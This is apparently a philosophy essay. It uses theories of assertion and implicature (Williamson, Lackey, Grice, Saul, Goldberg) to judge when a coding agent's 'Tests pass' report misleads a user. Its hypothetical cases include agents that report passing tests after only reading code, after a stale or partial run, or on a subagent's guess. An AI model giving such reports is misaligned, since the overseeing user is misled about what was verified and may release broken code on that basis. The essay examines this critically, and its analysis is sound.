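Benton uses the standard that the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson made famous, that one must assert something only if one knows it. Gunlogson describes a similar proposal from 1979 by the linguist Gerald Gazdar, on which asserting a declarative sentence commits the speaker to knowing that it is true. Williamson goes further and holds that the knowledge rule makes assertion the kind of act it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, he compares someone who asserts without knowing to someone who gives an order without the authority to give it. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) sets out his reasoning that anyone who does something that requires authority represents himself as having that authority, so anyone who asserts something represents himself as knowing it. Under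 the knowledge rule, a speaker who has excellent evidence for a claim still should not assert it unless he knows it.

Lottery tickets are the standard illustration. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (Hinchman 2013) discusses a speaker who says "Your ticket's a loser" based only on the odds. If there are 10,000 tickets and one winner, she is 99.99% likely to be right. Many people still find the statement improper before the result is out, and many also think she doesn't know that the ticket will lose. Williamson's supporters say the statement is improper because she lacks this knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst, however, hear nothing wrong with saying "It'll be Claire" when Claire's chance is only one in four.

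A coding agent could easily make a lottery assertion. Suppose 9,999 of its last 10,000 repairs passed their tests, and it reports "Tests pass" based only on this record, without reading the new code. The user would probably object that it had no evidence about *this* repair. The agent in case C could answer that objection better because it read the code it was reporting on.

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", even though both halves could be true. This is one form of Moore's paradox, and Gunlogson's sentence about the cat is another. Moore explained that by asserting that dogs bark you imply that you know it, using the word that Grice avoided. On Williamson's account, if the second half is true, the speaker had no right to assert the first. But "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" strikes many people as just as bad. Partly for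 this reason, Jason Stanley has proposed a norm of certainty, which most philosophers would find too demanding. Unless knowing something requires being certain of it, the oddity of these sentences is a poor guide to how much evidence a speaker needs.

Peter Unger observed that "How do you know?" is rarely an inappropriate reply to an assertion, even though the speaker has said nothing about knowing. She can't dismiss the question by saying that she never claimed to know. If she replies "Well, I think so", she has replaced her statement with a weaker one. Williamson adds two blunter replies, "Do you know that?" and "You don't know that!", which challenge or deny her right to make the assertion.

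A user can put Unger's question to a coding agent. In case A, the agent can truthfully reply that it ran the full suite after its last edit. In case C, it can truthfully reply that it read the code carefully. The user may find the second reply less reassuring, but it also answers her question.

### Weaker standards

Turri notes in *You gotta believe* that critics more often find the knowledge norm too strong than too weak. Suppose a speaker says that the bank is open and has every reason to think so, but a burst pipe has just forced it to close. She has broken Williamson's rule, yet it seems harsh to say that she did wrong. Defenders of the rule answer that she has a good excuse, and that people need excuses only when they have broken a rule. Critics reply that this defence is too general, or that it multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper.

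Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey both propose a lower standard than knowledge. Douven requires an assertion to be rationally credible to the speaker, and Lackey requires it to be reasonable for the speaker to believe. Neither requires the speaker to actually believe it. Lackey argues from what she calls selfless assertions, in which a speaker asserts something she doesn't believe, even though she recognises that her evidence is good enough for knowledge. Her reasons for not believing it have nothing to do with the evidence. In the example from which Benton borrowed his juror, Martin is a racist who can see that the evidence favours the defendant. He doesn't believe that the man is innocent, but says that he is. Lackey thinks this is a proper assertion. Williamson's norm forbids it, because knowing something requires believing it.

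This is why Benton continues Martin's conversation with Jane. Lackey's rule permits all of Martin's baffling remarks. She explains their oddity by a separate rule against misleading people, but Benton objects that this rule would also rule out Martin's original statement, since it leads Jane to think he believes it. Douven first suggested that Moore's sentences sound odd because we so rarely hear them, but later withdrew that explanation as inadequate. Lackey's and Douven's standards also permit "Your ticket's a loser", so both have to explain away the sense that something is wrong with it.

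Benton's argument in this exchange seems stronger for human conversation. For AI agents, though, a standard like Lackey's has a practical advantage, because one can apply it without deciding whether a language model believes anything. An auditor could read the transcript and ask whether what the agent had seen by the end made its claim reasonable.

Matthew Weiner defends a truth norm, which requires only that an assertion be true. He argues partly from predictions, which people properly make without knowing that they will come true. "Tests pass" in case C is like a prediction, since the agent is in effect forecasting what a run would show. All four reports are true, so they all satisfy this norm. Its defenders can still criticise a careless agent, because a speaker who must say only what is true should have some evidence for what they say.

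### Cases A to D under these standards

The report in case A meets every one of these standards except perhaps certainty, since a test can occasionally pass by accident.

In case B, much depends on what the agent left out. If it ran every test that its edit could affect, and the others had passed before, it may well know that the whole suite passes. If it ran the suite before its last edit, its evidence is about an earlier version of the code. Suppose that edit rewrote a loop and happened to do no harm. The agent is then like the person who looks at the stopped clock, because its belief is based on normally good evidence but is true by luck. Williamson's norm rules out the report. Douven's and Lackey's standards probably do too, because it isn't reasonable for the agent to ignore its own record, which shows that the edit came after the run. If the edit only corrected a spelling mistake in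 a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, the old result is still good evidence and the report meets all three standards.

In case C, reading a three-line function may be enough for the agent to know that the function is correct. But "Tests pass" is a claim about the test suite. To know it, the agent must also know what the tests check and that nothing else, such as missing software, would make them fail. The agent may know all this if it has read the function and the few tests that depend on it, and knows that the rest of the project was in order. With a tangled function in a large project, it almost certainly does not. In intermediate cases, careful reading makes it reasonable to believe that the tests pass but doesn't amount to knowledge. Douven and Lackey would then allow the agent to write "Tests pass", while Williamson would require something weaker, such as "The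 tests should pass."

In case D the agent relies on what the subagent tells it, and people learn much of what they know by being told. The main agent can know that the tests pass if the subagent ran the suite on the finished code and said so, but not if the subagent guessed and sent the same message. Under Williamson's norm, whether the main agent's report is proper therefore depends on something it may be unable to see. Under Lackey's, it depends on whether the main agent had good reason to trust the subagent, for example because it had asked for a full run and received a plausible count of the tests.

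Another of Lackey's examples suggests that knowledge may not be enough in case D. Before a doctor sees her patient about his test results, she has time only for a brief word with the laboratory specialist, who tells her that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows the diagnosis but nothing else about the results. Lackey argues that the doctor should not simply assert the diagnosis to the patient, because people expect an expert to have used her own expertise. Benton has challenged Lackey's use of such cases. If Lackey is right, and if users treat a coding agent as an expert, then "Tests pass" in case D may be improper even when the subagent did everything well. The agent could avoid the problem by writing "The subagent reports that the tests pass."

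### The gap between adequate evidence and a particular check

Lackey's complaint about the doctor concerns the kind of evidence she has. The other standards ask only whether a speaker's evidence is good enough, and there is usually more than one way to get good enough evidence. A woman may know that a shop is open because she looked through the window, because she telephoned, or because she met a friend coming out with a full bag. When she says "The shop's open", her hearer can presume that she found out somehow, but he can't presume that she telephoned. To get from "Tests pass" to a test run, a user similarly needs an extra premise:

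1. The agent has adequate evidence that the tests pass.
2. Only a full run on the finished code would give it adequate evidence.
3. So the agent ran the full suite on the finished code.

A norm of assertion can support the first premise but not the second, which is a claim about this particular software. The second premise may be close to the truth for a change to forty files in a payment system, but it is probably false for a three-line function with two simple tests. A user who knows how complicated the repair was may be entitled to conclude that the agent ran the tests, but her conclusion then rests on what she knows about the job as well as on the fact that the agent made an assertion.

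The test that Gunlogson applied to belief shows the same gap between claiming adequate evidence and claiming to have run the tests. "The repair works, but I have no good evidence that it does" sounds almost as absurd as Moore's sentence about dogs. "The repair works; I haven't run the tests, but I traced each one through the code by hand" is coherent. If every assertion about a repair committed the agent to a test run, the second sentence would sound as absurd as the first. Some readers will hear a contradiction if "Tests pass" replaces "The repair works", but only because they take "Tests pass" to report a run.

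A principle from the philosophers Fantl and McGrath, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, would connect the knowledge norm more closely with checking. They hold that if you know something, you may properly stop inquiring into it. So if the agent ought to have gone on to run the tests, it did not know that they would pass, and by Williamson's norm it should not have said that they did. The user would then have a complaint wherever a run was necessary, but not where reading was enough to give the agent knowledge, because the agent then had no duty to inquire further.

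The verdict on case C therefore depends on how good the agent's reading was. If the reading was inadequate, the agent misled a user who presumed its evidence was adequate, even though the agent was sincere and the tests do pass. If the reading was adequate, her presumption was correct. She may also have believed that the agent ran the tests, but the presumption of adequate evidence did not entitle her to that belief.

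Gunlogson would widen the Quality maxims so that speakers need evidence for everything they communicate, including what they only imply. One of her examples is Samuel Bronston, an American film producer who was questioned under oath about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that the company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account there for five years. A jury convicted him of perjury. The United States Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict because the perjury law covers what a witness states, not what he implies. Gunlogson still counts the answer as deceitful, and most people would agree. In case C, the agent's own record shows that it did not run the tests. If its report implied that it had, it would break Gunlogson's wider maxim, however carefully it had read the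 code.

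## The view that checking is implied by some wordings and requests

An agent that writes "I ran the tests and they pass" says outright that it ran them. If a user asks it to make sure the tests pass and it answers "Tests pass," it may only imply that it ran them. If she asks it to correct the spelling in a comment and it answers "Done," it probably neither says nor implies that it ran them. On the view that the wording and the request determine whether a check is implied, the presumption of adequate evidence is too general for the user to infer any particular check from it. She has to consider what the agent wrote, what it could have written instead, and what she asked for.

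### Six ways to report one repair

An agent could give any of the six reports in this table after the same repair. The middle column gives only what the agent says, in Grice's narrow sense of "say". The last column gives what a user might take the report to imply if she knows that the agent was able to run the tests.

| Wording | What the agent says | What it may imply |
|---|---|---|
| "Done." | It has finished the job that the user gave it. | It did whatever normally belongs to such a job, perhaps including a test run. |
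| "Tests pass." | The tests pass on the code as it now stands. | It knows this from a test run. |
| "All tests passed." | Someone or something ran the tests, and none failed. | The run covered the whole suite and the finished code. |
| "I ran the tests and they pass." | The agent itself ran the tests, and they pass. | It ran them after its last edit. |
| "Verified." | It has established that the repair works. | It did so by running the tests. |
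| "Should work now." | It expects the repair to work. | It has not confirmed this with a run. |

"Tests pass" and "All tests passed" can make different claims, though the difference is easy to overlook. English speakers use the simple present for standing facts as well as events, so "This car does 120 miles an hour" can be true of a car that nobody has driven that fast, while "The car did 120" is false unless somebody has. Similarly, "Tests pass" can mean that the tests would pass if someone ran them, but "All tests passed" reports an event. No such event took place in case C, so an agent that wrote "All tests passed" there would have made a contradicted claim, however carefully it had read the code.

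Some readers may take "Tests pass", too, as a report that the tests were run, perhaps because programmers often write it just after watching them pass. Those readers can object to case C without any theory of implicature. The theory matters for readers who take the phrase as the looser claim.

Even a report as explicit as "I ran the tests and they pass" leaves the user to infer when the agent ran them. If the agent ran the full suite and then made one more edit, both halves of the sentence are true in case B. The user will still suppose that the run came after the last edit, because otherwise it would be a poor reason to believe that the tests pass.

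"Verified" is vague about method. You verify a date by looking it up, but you might verify a repair by running it or, if it is three simple lines long, by rereading it carefully. The content of "Done" depends on the job. Grice's notion of what is said includes whatever the words refer to on the occasion. If the user wrote "Fix this function and run the full suite," an agent that answers "Done" therefore says that it has done both, which would be false in case C.

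### Working out the check from the request

Suppose the user wrote, "Fix this function and make sure the tests pass," and the agent replied, "Done. Tests pass." The argument that Grice required for a conversational implicature could then go like this:

1. I asked the agent to repair the function and to make sure that the tests pass, so a relevant report will tell me whether it has done both.
2. It has written "Tests pass," and I have no reason to think that it is opting out.
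3. This answers my second request only if the agent thinks that it has made sure.
4. The usual way to make sure that tests pass is to run them, and the agent knows this as well as I do.
5. The agent can expect me to see all this, and it has added nothing to stop me.
6. So it implies that it ran the tests.

The agent's defender can dispute step 3 by reading "make sure" differently. If I tell you to make sure the gate is shut, I may want you to shut it or to check it. Perhaps the user only wanted the agent to make the tests pass, which it did in case C. But "Fix this function" already asked for working code, so on this reading the rest of her sentence adds little. An agent that assumes she had a reason for adding it should infer that she wanted a check.

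Step 4 is more open to doubt. Grice noted that a hearer can often explain a remark in several ways, and that the speaker then implies only that one or another of the explanations is right. The agent might have made sure by running the suite, by having a subagent run it, or by tracing every test through the code. If these were equally likely, "Tests pass" would imply only that it had done one of them. They usually aren't, because tracing a whole suite by hand is slow and unreliable, while running it often takes one command. But the step depends on what both sides know. If a chatbot gives the same answer to the same request, a user who knows it cannot run code will take the answer as an opinion.

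If the user wrote only "Fix this function," step 1 fails, because she didn't ask about tests. She can still wonder why the agent mentioned them. The natural explanation is that it meant "Tests pass" to support "Done", but the statement can do this only if the agent had some basis for it besides its belief that the repair is good. In case C it may have had none, since it read the code, concluded that the repair was right, and inferred that the tests would pass. The mention of tests therefore gives the user some reason to expect that the agent ran them, but less than an explicit request would, since the agent may have mentioned them simply to describe the state of the code.

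### Working out the check from what the agent could have written

A user can also reason from the words that the agent passed over:

1. The agent could have written "Tests should pass" at the cost of one more word.
2. A cooperative agent that had only read the code would have written that.
3. It wrote "Tests pass," which is a stronger claim.
4. So it had a stronger basis than reading, and the obvious one is a run.

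Step 2 needs support, and linguists have studied something close to it. In *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, von Fintel and Gillies (2010) describe Billy, who sees pouring rain through the window. She can say "It's raining," but "It must be raining" would be odd. If she sees only people coming in with wet umbrellas, and knows that only rain could explain them, she can say either. Von Fintel and Gillies conclude that "must" signals an indirect inference. They also give the example of someone who knows that a ball is in box A, B or C and has ruled out A and B. That person can say "So it must be in C" with complete certainty. This example counts against the view, held by many linguists, that "must" signals weaker commitment. They held it because "The keys must be in the drawer" inspires less confidence than "The keys are in the drawer."

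On their analysis, "must" presupposes that the speaker's direct information, meaning what she has observed or learned from trustworthy reports, does not directly settle the question. In the umbrella case, Billy has two pieces of direct information: people's rain gear is wet, and it gets wet only when it rains. She has to combine them to conclude that it is raining. The agent in case C may be in the same position, if it has seen what the function does and what the tests require and has combined the two. It could then aptly write "The tests must be passing now." The agent in case A could not, because the test output directly settles the question.

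In practice an agent is more likely to write "should" than "must". Copley (2004) notes that one can say "Zoe should win, in fact, she will win." She takes "should" to express an expectation that things will go as they normally do, without a commitment that they will. "Should work now" therefore allows for a missing library or unusual setting that running the code would have exposed. Von Fintel and Gillies leave it open whether "should" signals indirect evidence in exactly the same way as "must", but it seems to do something similar in task reports. If an agent wrote "Tests should pass" just after seeing the whole suite pass, the user would wonder what had gone wrong.

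But von Fintel and Gillies also give a reason to reject step 2. They considered explaining the indirectness of "must" by its contrast with the flat statement, but abandoned the idea because a flat statement does not convey that the speaker has direct evidence. Billy may say "It's raining" after seeing only umbrellas. By the same reasoning, an agent may write "Tests pass" after only a careful reading, and the user cannot conclude from the missing "should" that it did more.

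Goodhue (2017), in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known*, argues instead that "must" is appropriate only when the speaker does not know that the claim is true, whatever kind of evidence she has. If "should" works the same way, an agent that says the tests pass, without "should", implies at most that it knows they pass, and it could know that about a three-line function without running them. Von Fintel and Gillies still defended their competing account in *Still going strong* (2021), so the argument from alternatives can't rest on an agreed theory of these words.

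How people use these wordings further supports the argument. In *Definitely, maybe*, Degen, Trotzke and colleagues (2019) gave 40 English speakers evidence about everyday matters, such as whether it was raining or whether dinner was ready. The participants then chose whether to give a friend in a windowless room the flat statement or a version with "must", "probably" or "might". They were more likely to choose the flat statement when the evidence was stronger, and also when it was direct.

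Degen and colleagues then put 60 other participants in the friend's position. These listeners rated the claim 0.24 more likely to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a flat statement than after a "must" statement. After flat statements, they also chose stronger evidence as what the speaker probably had, and chose direct evidence more often. The experiment did not include "should", and none of the speakers was a machine. Strong evidence was also not always direct, since one of the three pieces that participants rated strongest was an inference that the coffee must be cold because it had stood on the table for an hour.

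These results show a tendency, so a flat report is evidence that the agent ran the tests but does not guarantee it. The strength of that evidence depends on what agents write when they have run nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all agents run the test suite and always write "Tests pass," while the other half only read the code. If those that only read the code write "Tests pass" 30% of the time and "Tests should pass" otherwise, a user who sees "Tests pass" can be about 77% confident that the agent ran the suite (0.5 divided by 0.65). If they write it 90% of the time, she can be only about 53% confident, barely more than the 50% she started with.

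The agent could also have used a stronger wording, "I ran the tests and they pass," and a suspicious user might conclude from the shorter report that it had not run them. But the agent may simply have been brief. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues write in *The lady doth protest too much!* that a speaker who states her justification is being somewhat redundant if her hearer already assumes that she is following the Quality maxims. Their experiment on people justifying their actions found that seemingly unnecessary reasons can suggest that the speaker expected disagreement. It was less clear whether this also made the reasons less persuasive. Grice similarly described a man who, when asked whether something is so, insists that it is certain and lists his evidence, which may make the hearer doubt him. So an agent in case A has a reason to leave out "I ran the tests", at least if the user already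 trusts it. Brevity is a weaker reason for leaving out "should", since that saves only one word.

### Cancelling the suggestion of a check

When asked to "Fix this function," an agent can naturally reply, "Done, though I have not run the tests." The second clause withdraws any suggestion that the agent ran the tests, but it doesn't contradict "Done," so by saying "Done" the agent had at most implied that it ran them. If the request was "Fix this function and run the full suite," the same reply either contradicts itself or amounts to an admission that the job isn't done. An agent that answered this second request with only "Done" would have said, not just implied, that it had run the tests.

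"Tests pass, but I have no evidence for it" goes wrong for another reason. Readers presume that an agent has adequate evidence for anything it asserts, and here the agent denies having any. By contrast, "Tests pass. I haven't run them since my last edit, but that edit only corrected a comment" makes sense and is useful, though some readers may find its opening a little bold. An agent can therefore cancel the suggestion that it ran a particular check, as long as it still has other evidence for its claim.

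The same test separates the remaining wordings. "All tests passed, though nothing ran them" is a contradiction. "I ran the tests and they pass, though I changed the code afterwards" is consistent, but most users who read it would run the tests again. "Verified, by reading only" is also consistent, though "verified" is a little strong for reading alone. "Should work now, and in fact I have just run the tests and they pass" is as acceptable as Copley's sentence about Zoe, so an agent that writes "should" implies, but does not state, that it has not confirmed the result.

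Grice's companion test is whether an implicature survives rewording, as it should if it depends on what the speaker says and not on her exact phrase. "The suite is green" and "Nothing in the test suite fails" seem to suggest that the agent ran the tests about as strongly as "Tests pass" does. To avoid suggesting this, an agent has to weaken its claim or cancel the implicature.

Cancellation is limited evidence that something was implied. "Done, though I haven't renamed the file" is coherent, yet nobody would say that a bare "Done" implied a new file name. Cancellation can show that the agent did not *say* it ran the tests, but the user still needs the argument from the request or from the alternatives to show that the agent implied it. The agent also has to include the cancelling clause in the report. If it waits until the user has accepted the code to admit that it ran nothing, it is correcting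 a false impression that she has already acted on.

### Silence about a skipped check

An agent that replies "Done" to "Fix this function" without mentioning tests may violate Grice's maxim of Quantity by giving less information than the exchange requires. This could be true even if its evidence is adequate. For example, the agent might know from reading three simple lines that they are right, but the user may still need to know that nobody has run them.

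Grice's discussion of indefinite phrases suggests how to tell what an exchange requires. A speaker who says that X found a tortoise in "a house" leaves out whose house it was. Grice thought she should include such a detail if it would let the hearer answer a considerable variety of further questions without asking. "I haven't run the tests" easily meets this standard, because it helps the user decide whether to run them herself, how closely to read the changes and whether to release them tonight. "I didn't look for security holes" meets it if the function handles passwords, but hardly does if the function centres a heading. This partly answers the worry that a user could read any check she liked into a short report.

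It is harder to say what a user should conclude when an agent's report doesn't mention tests. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) argues that if a listener expects a speaker to present the strongest case available, weak evidence implies that the speaker has nothing stronger. An agent that wants the user to accept its work would surely mention a passing test suite. "I reread the code and it looks right" therefore suggests that the agent has no test results to show, and a bare "Done" may suggest the same.

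People also leave out things that are routine. A surgeon who tells a patient that the operation went well does not add that she washed her hands, and the patient does not conclude that she didn't. If the user has set up the project so the agent runs the test suite after every change, she can expect it to mention only the exceptions, and she can take its silence as a sign that it ran the suite. Without such an arrangement, "Done" is a poor basis for concluding either that the agent ran the suite or that it didn't.

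### Whether an agent needs an intention to imply something

Many philosophers hold that what a speaker implies is part of what she means, and that what she means depends on her intentions. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, argues that inferences the speaker did not intend should not count as conversational implicatures. If she is right, and a language model has no intentions about what its readers will believe, then "Tests pass" implies nothing when an agent writes it, and anything more the user concludes is her own inference, as it would be if she were reading a thermometer.

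*Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated* (Saul 2002) provides a reply. Saul points out that Grice defined what a speaker means entirely by her intentions, but included in his definition of conversational implicature a condition about what the hearer has to suppose. The speaker's intentions are therefore not enough to create a conversational implicature. In an example from the philosopher Wayne Davis, Carl says that he feels sick and Diane answers, "A flying saucer is nearby." Davis allows that Diane might be implying that Carl could get help from the doctors on board. Saul finds this hard to accept, because Carl has no way to work it out.

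That example shows at most that an intention is not sufficient. Saul suggests that it may not be necessary either. She imagines writing a reference for Roland, a terrible philosopher whom she likes. She describes his courses and topics at length but does not judge his ability. She knows that the hiring committee can work out what she is avoiding, but hopes that they will read too fast and give him the job. Her letter meets all three of Grice's conditions for implying that Roland is a bad philosopher, although she does not want the committee to believe this.

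Saul thinks Grice's definition is useful because it shows when a speaker has met her responsibilities. In another of her examples, she writes a letter saying that Wesley's main virtues as a philosopher include punctuality and "an attractive choice of fonts". The committee skims the letter, hires him and later complains. She can answer that she had made her opinion available and they should have seen it. Márton and Bárány also read Saul as finding in Grice a concern with the norms of language use, partly from the audience's side. Bianchi partly agrees, since she counts an intended message as an implicature if the speaker has made her intention available, even when the audience misses it.

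If implication depends on what the audience has to suppose, a user can ask what "Tests pass" entitles her to infer without first settling whether the agent intended her to believe it. The same standard can count against the user. Saul uses the term "audience-implicature" for what an audience takes a speaker to imply, rightly or wrongly. In her example, she believes that Felix, an excellent philosopher, is applying for a typing job, so she praises only his typing and punctuality, and a philosophy committee wrongly concludes that she thinks he is bad at philosophy. An agent with no indication that the user cared about tests might similarly argue that she had misread its report, but it couldn't if she had asked it to make sure that the tests passed.

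Saul's argument leaves the speaker's mind partly in the definition. Grice's third condition requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out the implicature, and Saul herself declines to commit to implicatures that nobody meant, calling the issues "incredibly tricky". An agent might meet this condition in the same weak sense in which it believes that the tests pass, by acting as a speaker who thought so would. For instance, it might add "not run" when it has skipped the tests and leave the words out when it has run them. Anyone who finds this sense too weak can follow Bianchi and deny that the result is an implicature. The user may still have formed a false belief that the report's wording and setting made reasonable. If so, the agent has misled her in the broad sense, which requires no intent.

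### Cases B, C and D under different requests

Suppose the agent reports "Done. Tests pass" each time, and the user may presume that it is cooperating. If she wrote "Fix this function and make sure the tests pass," the agent in case C misled her, because it implied that it had run the tests when it had run nothing. This holds even if it had read three simple lines of code and knew the tests would pass, so that its report satisfied the presumption of adequate evidence. It could have avoided misleading her by adding that it had checked by reading the code.

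If the user had written only "Fix this function," her complaint in case C would be weaker. She would have had some reason to expect that the agent had run the tests, since "Tests pass" seemed to back up "Done" and the agent had not written "should". But neither reason required her to assume this, so the agent's defender can fairly say that she read more into the report than it contained. If she had told the agent not to run the tests because they take three hours, that instruction would have cancelled the implicature that it had run them. She should then have read "Tests pass" as a judgement based on reading the code, and the agent would not have misled her.

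In case B the agent did run tests, so the user is right to believe that under either request, but she may be wrong about how much the run covered. After "make sure the tests pass," she could expect a result for the whole suite that still held for the finished code. A partial run, or one from before a substantial edit, usually falls short of that. After "fix this function," she has less reason to expect a run of the whole suite, since "Tests pass" without "all" might mean only the tests for that function. But she can still infer from the present tense that the claim is about the code she has received. An agent that rewrote a loop after its run therefore misled her about how current the result was, whichever request she had made.

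In case D, whether the report misleads the user depends on what the subagent did. "Tests pass" doesn't specify who ran the tests, and people commonly use flat statements to pass on reports they trust. Von Fintel and Gillies note that someone who has read about last night's basketball in the newspaper doesn't say "The Knicks must have lost again." If the subagent ran the full suite on the finished code, the main agent can write "Tests pass" under either request without misleading the user about whether the tests had run. If the subagent only guessed, she forms the same false belief as in case C, and the main agent may share it. Her complaint against the main agent is again stronger if she had asked it to make sure, because it then needed some reason to think that the subagent had run the suite. If the main agent had used "apparently", which von Fintel and Gillies suggest as a better word than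 "must" for second-hand information, she would at least have known that it was relying on someone else's word.

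## How purpose and stakes change what counts as adequate evidence

To infer from "Tests pass" that the agent ran the tests, a user must assume that nothing less than a run would have given it adequate evidence. That assumption may be false for a script she will delete tomorrow and true for code that handles payments, even if the agent read both equally carefully and was equally likely to be right about each. If so, she can sometimes infer a run from a report that doesn't mention one, even if she didn't ask for one, provided that she and the agent both know what the code is for.

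### Goldberg's flexible standard

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that the strictness of the adequate-evidence maxim depends on the conversation. In a passage that Benton quotes, he writes that "mutual beliefs regarding the needs and expectations" of the participants determine how much evidence is adequate. Elsewhere he ties adequacy to the accepted purpose of the exchange, a phrase from Grice's Cooperative Principle. A speaker who says "The chemist's is open" needs more evidence if the listener is a friend who has run out of insulin than if the listener is a friend out for a stroll, as long as speaker and listener both know about the insulin.

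Suppose the user in case C mentioned that the repair would go into a payment system that evening and that the test suite takes five minutes. Her only request was "Fix this function," so she did not directly ask for a check. But she had made clear what she needed the report for, and she could expect the agent to treat reading a tangled function as a poor basis for releasing payment code. On Goldberg's view, she may take "Tests pass" to be based on a test run, and an agent that only read the code has misled her. If she had said instead that she was trying out an idea and would throw the code away, reading the code might have been adequate, and she could infer only that the agent had some reasonable basis for its claim.

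Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly asks whether standards of truthfulness for chatbots vary with the subject under discussion. It looks for norms that suit whole domains, such as science, democratic debate and creative work. Goldberg's standard could vary even within a domain, so that two reports on the same function might need different evidence on different days.

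### Assertion, the word "know", and knowledge itself

Goldberg's claim is about what a speaker needs in order to assert something. Other philosophers think the stakes affect knowledge, or the meaning of "know", and they usually argue from a story about a bank. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, has Bob and his wife driving home on a Friday with money to deposit. The queues are long, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. She points out that the bank may be closed, and he replies that he knows it will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, little depends on the deposit. In the other, an important cheque will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday.

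Keith DeRose defends contextualism, the view that the standard for "know" changes from one conversation to another, much as the standard for "tall" changes when people turn from jockeys to basketball players. Bob's claim "I know the bank will be open" can therefore be true when little depends on it and false when a lot does, even though his evidence is the same. Jason Stanley holds instead that "know" has a constant meaning, but that the stakes for Bob help determine whether he knows. Classical invariantists reject both views and think that practical concerns affect knowledge only indirectly, for instance by making Bob less confident.

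After reading the transcript of case C, a hobbyist might say that the agent knew the tests would pass, and a bank's auditor might say that it didn't. A contextualist can allow that both speak truly. On Stanley's view they can't both be right, and who is right depends partly on what was at stake for the agent. This is awkward for his view because a coding agent loses nothing if the payments fail. A defender would have to count the user's stakes as the agent's own because the agent works for the user, much as a surveyor has to consider the buyer's risk even though he doesn't share it.

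Either position, combined with the knowledge norm, makes the standard for assertion variable, since asserting becomes harder whenever knowing does. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, also reaches a variable standard, but by arguing that assertion requires certainty and that "certain", unlike "know", depends on context. Goldberg needs none of these claims, because the evidence that a speaker owes her hearer could vary with the stakes even if knowledge never did.

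### Benton's two demands

Although Benton concedes that the standard may vary, he says that anyone who proposes a variable one has two things to explain.

Some conversations supposedly require less than knowledge, so a speaker with moderately good evidence would be free to answer. One question is why "I don't know" is still an acceptable answer in those conversations.

Goldberg's defender can question how acceptable the reply "I don't know" is. Suppose you ask whether there is any milk left, and I saw half a bottle in the fridge this morning. "I don't know" might be true, but it would be rather unhelpful. In relaxed conversations where the reply sounds fine, the speaker usually has hardly any evidence, so she doesn't meet the lower standard either. Benton could answer that I ought to say "There was some this morning," which I do know. A contextualist has a neater response to Benton's demand.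 If the standard for "know" also drops in relaxed conversations, "I don't know" means that the speaker lacks even moderately good evidence, which is a good reason for not answering.

Benton also asks for an explanation of why the sentences that support the knowledge norm sound odd in every context. "Tests pass, but I don't know that they do" sounds as odd in a report on a throwaway script as in one on a payment system. A defender of a variable standard might say that knowledge is the default, which people relax only when both sides can see that less is enough. A speaker who mentions her ignorance suggests that it matters, and so restores the default. This is plausible but adds an assumption, and Benton's challenge is to show that a variable standard explains the patterns better and more simply than the knowledge norm does.

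A supporter of a fixed standard can also explain why the stakes seem to matter. The user with the throwaway script would be content with "The tests should pass," so the agent can write that. On this account, the stakes change how strong a report she needs, but the flat "Tests pass" requires the same evidence in every job. The supporter then disagrees with Goldberg only in cases where little depends on the answer. Neither would accept a quick reading as the basis for a flat report on payment code.

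Benton's broader argument, that Quality does not depend on the Cooperative Principle, weakens Goldberg's position less than it may seem to. Even if a hearer must presume that a speaker has adequate evidence before the two can cooperate, the purpose of their conversation could still determine how much evidence is adequate.

### Experiments on knowing and checking

Philosophers on both sides had assumed that ordinary speakers would judge the bank story as they did, and experimenters have since tested this. Rose and colleagues gave one of the two versions to each of 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Both versions ended by confirming that the bank would be open. The researchers analysed only the 3,530 people who correctly said how important the deposit was. Of these, 85% in the low-stakes group and 82% in the high-stakes group accepted Bob's statement that he knew. When the researchers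 offered the alternative that Bob only *thought* he knew, the figures fell to 63% and 58%, but the gap between the groups was still small.

Like the agent in case C, Bob is sincere and right and has some evidence, but he hasn't made the obvious check. Most people were willing to say he knew, and raising the stakes changed few minds.

Ángel Pinillos asked a different question and got a different result. In his experiment, which Rose and colleagues describe, a student called Peter has written a paper for an English class. In one version it is not very important that the paper be free of typos, and in the other it is very important. Pinillos asked participants how many times Peter has to proofread the paper before he knows that it has no typos. The median answer was two when the stakes were low and five when they were high. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Advances in Experimental Epistemology*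 describes a later experiment by Pinillos and Shawn Simpson, in which a mistake could let someone hijack a plane or merely keep a nice man out of first class, and the stakes again made a difference.

Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer, who review this research in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015), doubt that Pinillos's result has much to do with knowledge. Rose and colleagues report that the effect persisted when the question used "believes", "guesses" or "hopes" instead of "knows", yet a student can hope that a paper has no typos without proofreading it five times. Buckwalter and Schaffer therefore trace the effect to the words "has to", because a student with more to lose has to proofread more often, whichever verb the question uses. If they are right, the experiment is poor evidence about the word "know" but still good evidence that people expect more checking when more depends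 on the result.

*Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) used both kinds of question with the same six stories. It defines the stakes as the gap between how an action would turn out if some claim were true and if it were false. For a user who releases code without running the tests, this is the gap between working and broken code, which is larger for a payment system than for a toy. In one story, a researcher called Elaine makes a vaccine by following a checklist. An error would give one volunteer mild cold symptoms in the lowest-stakes of four versions and kill 100 volunteers painfully in the highest-stakes version.

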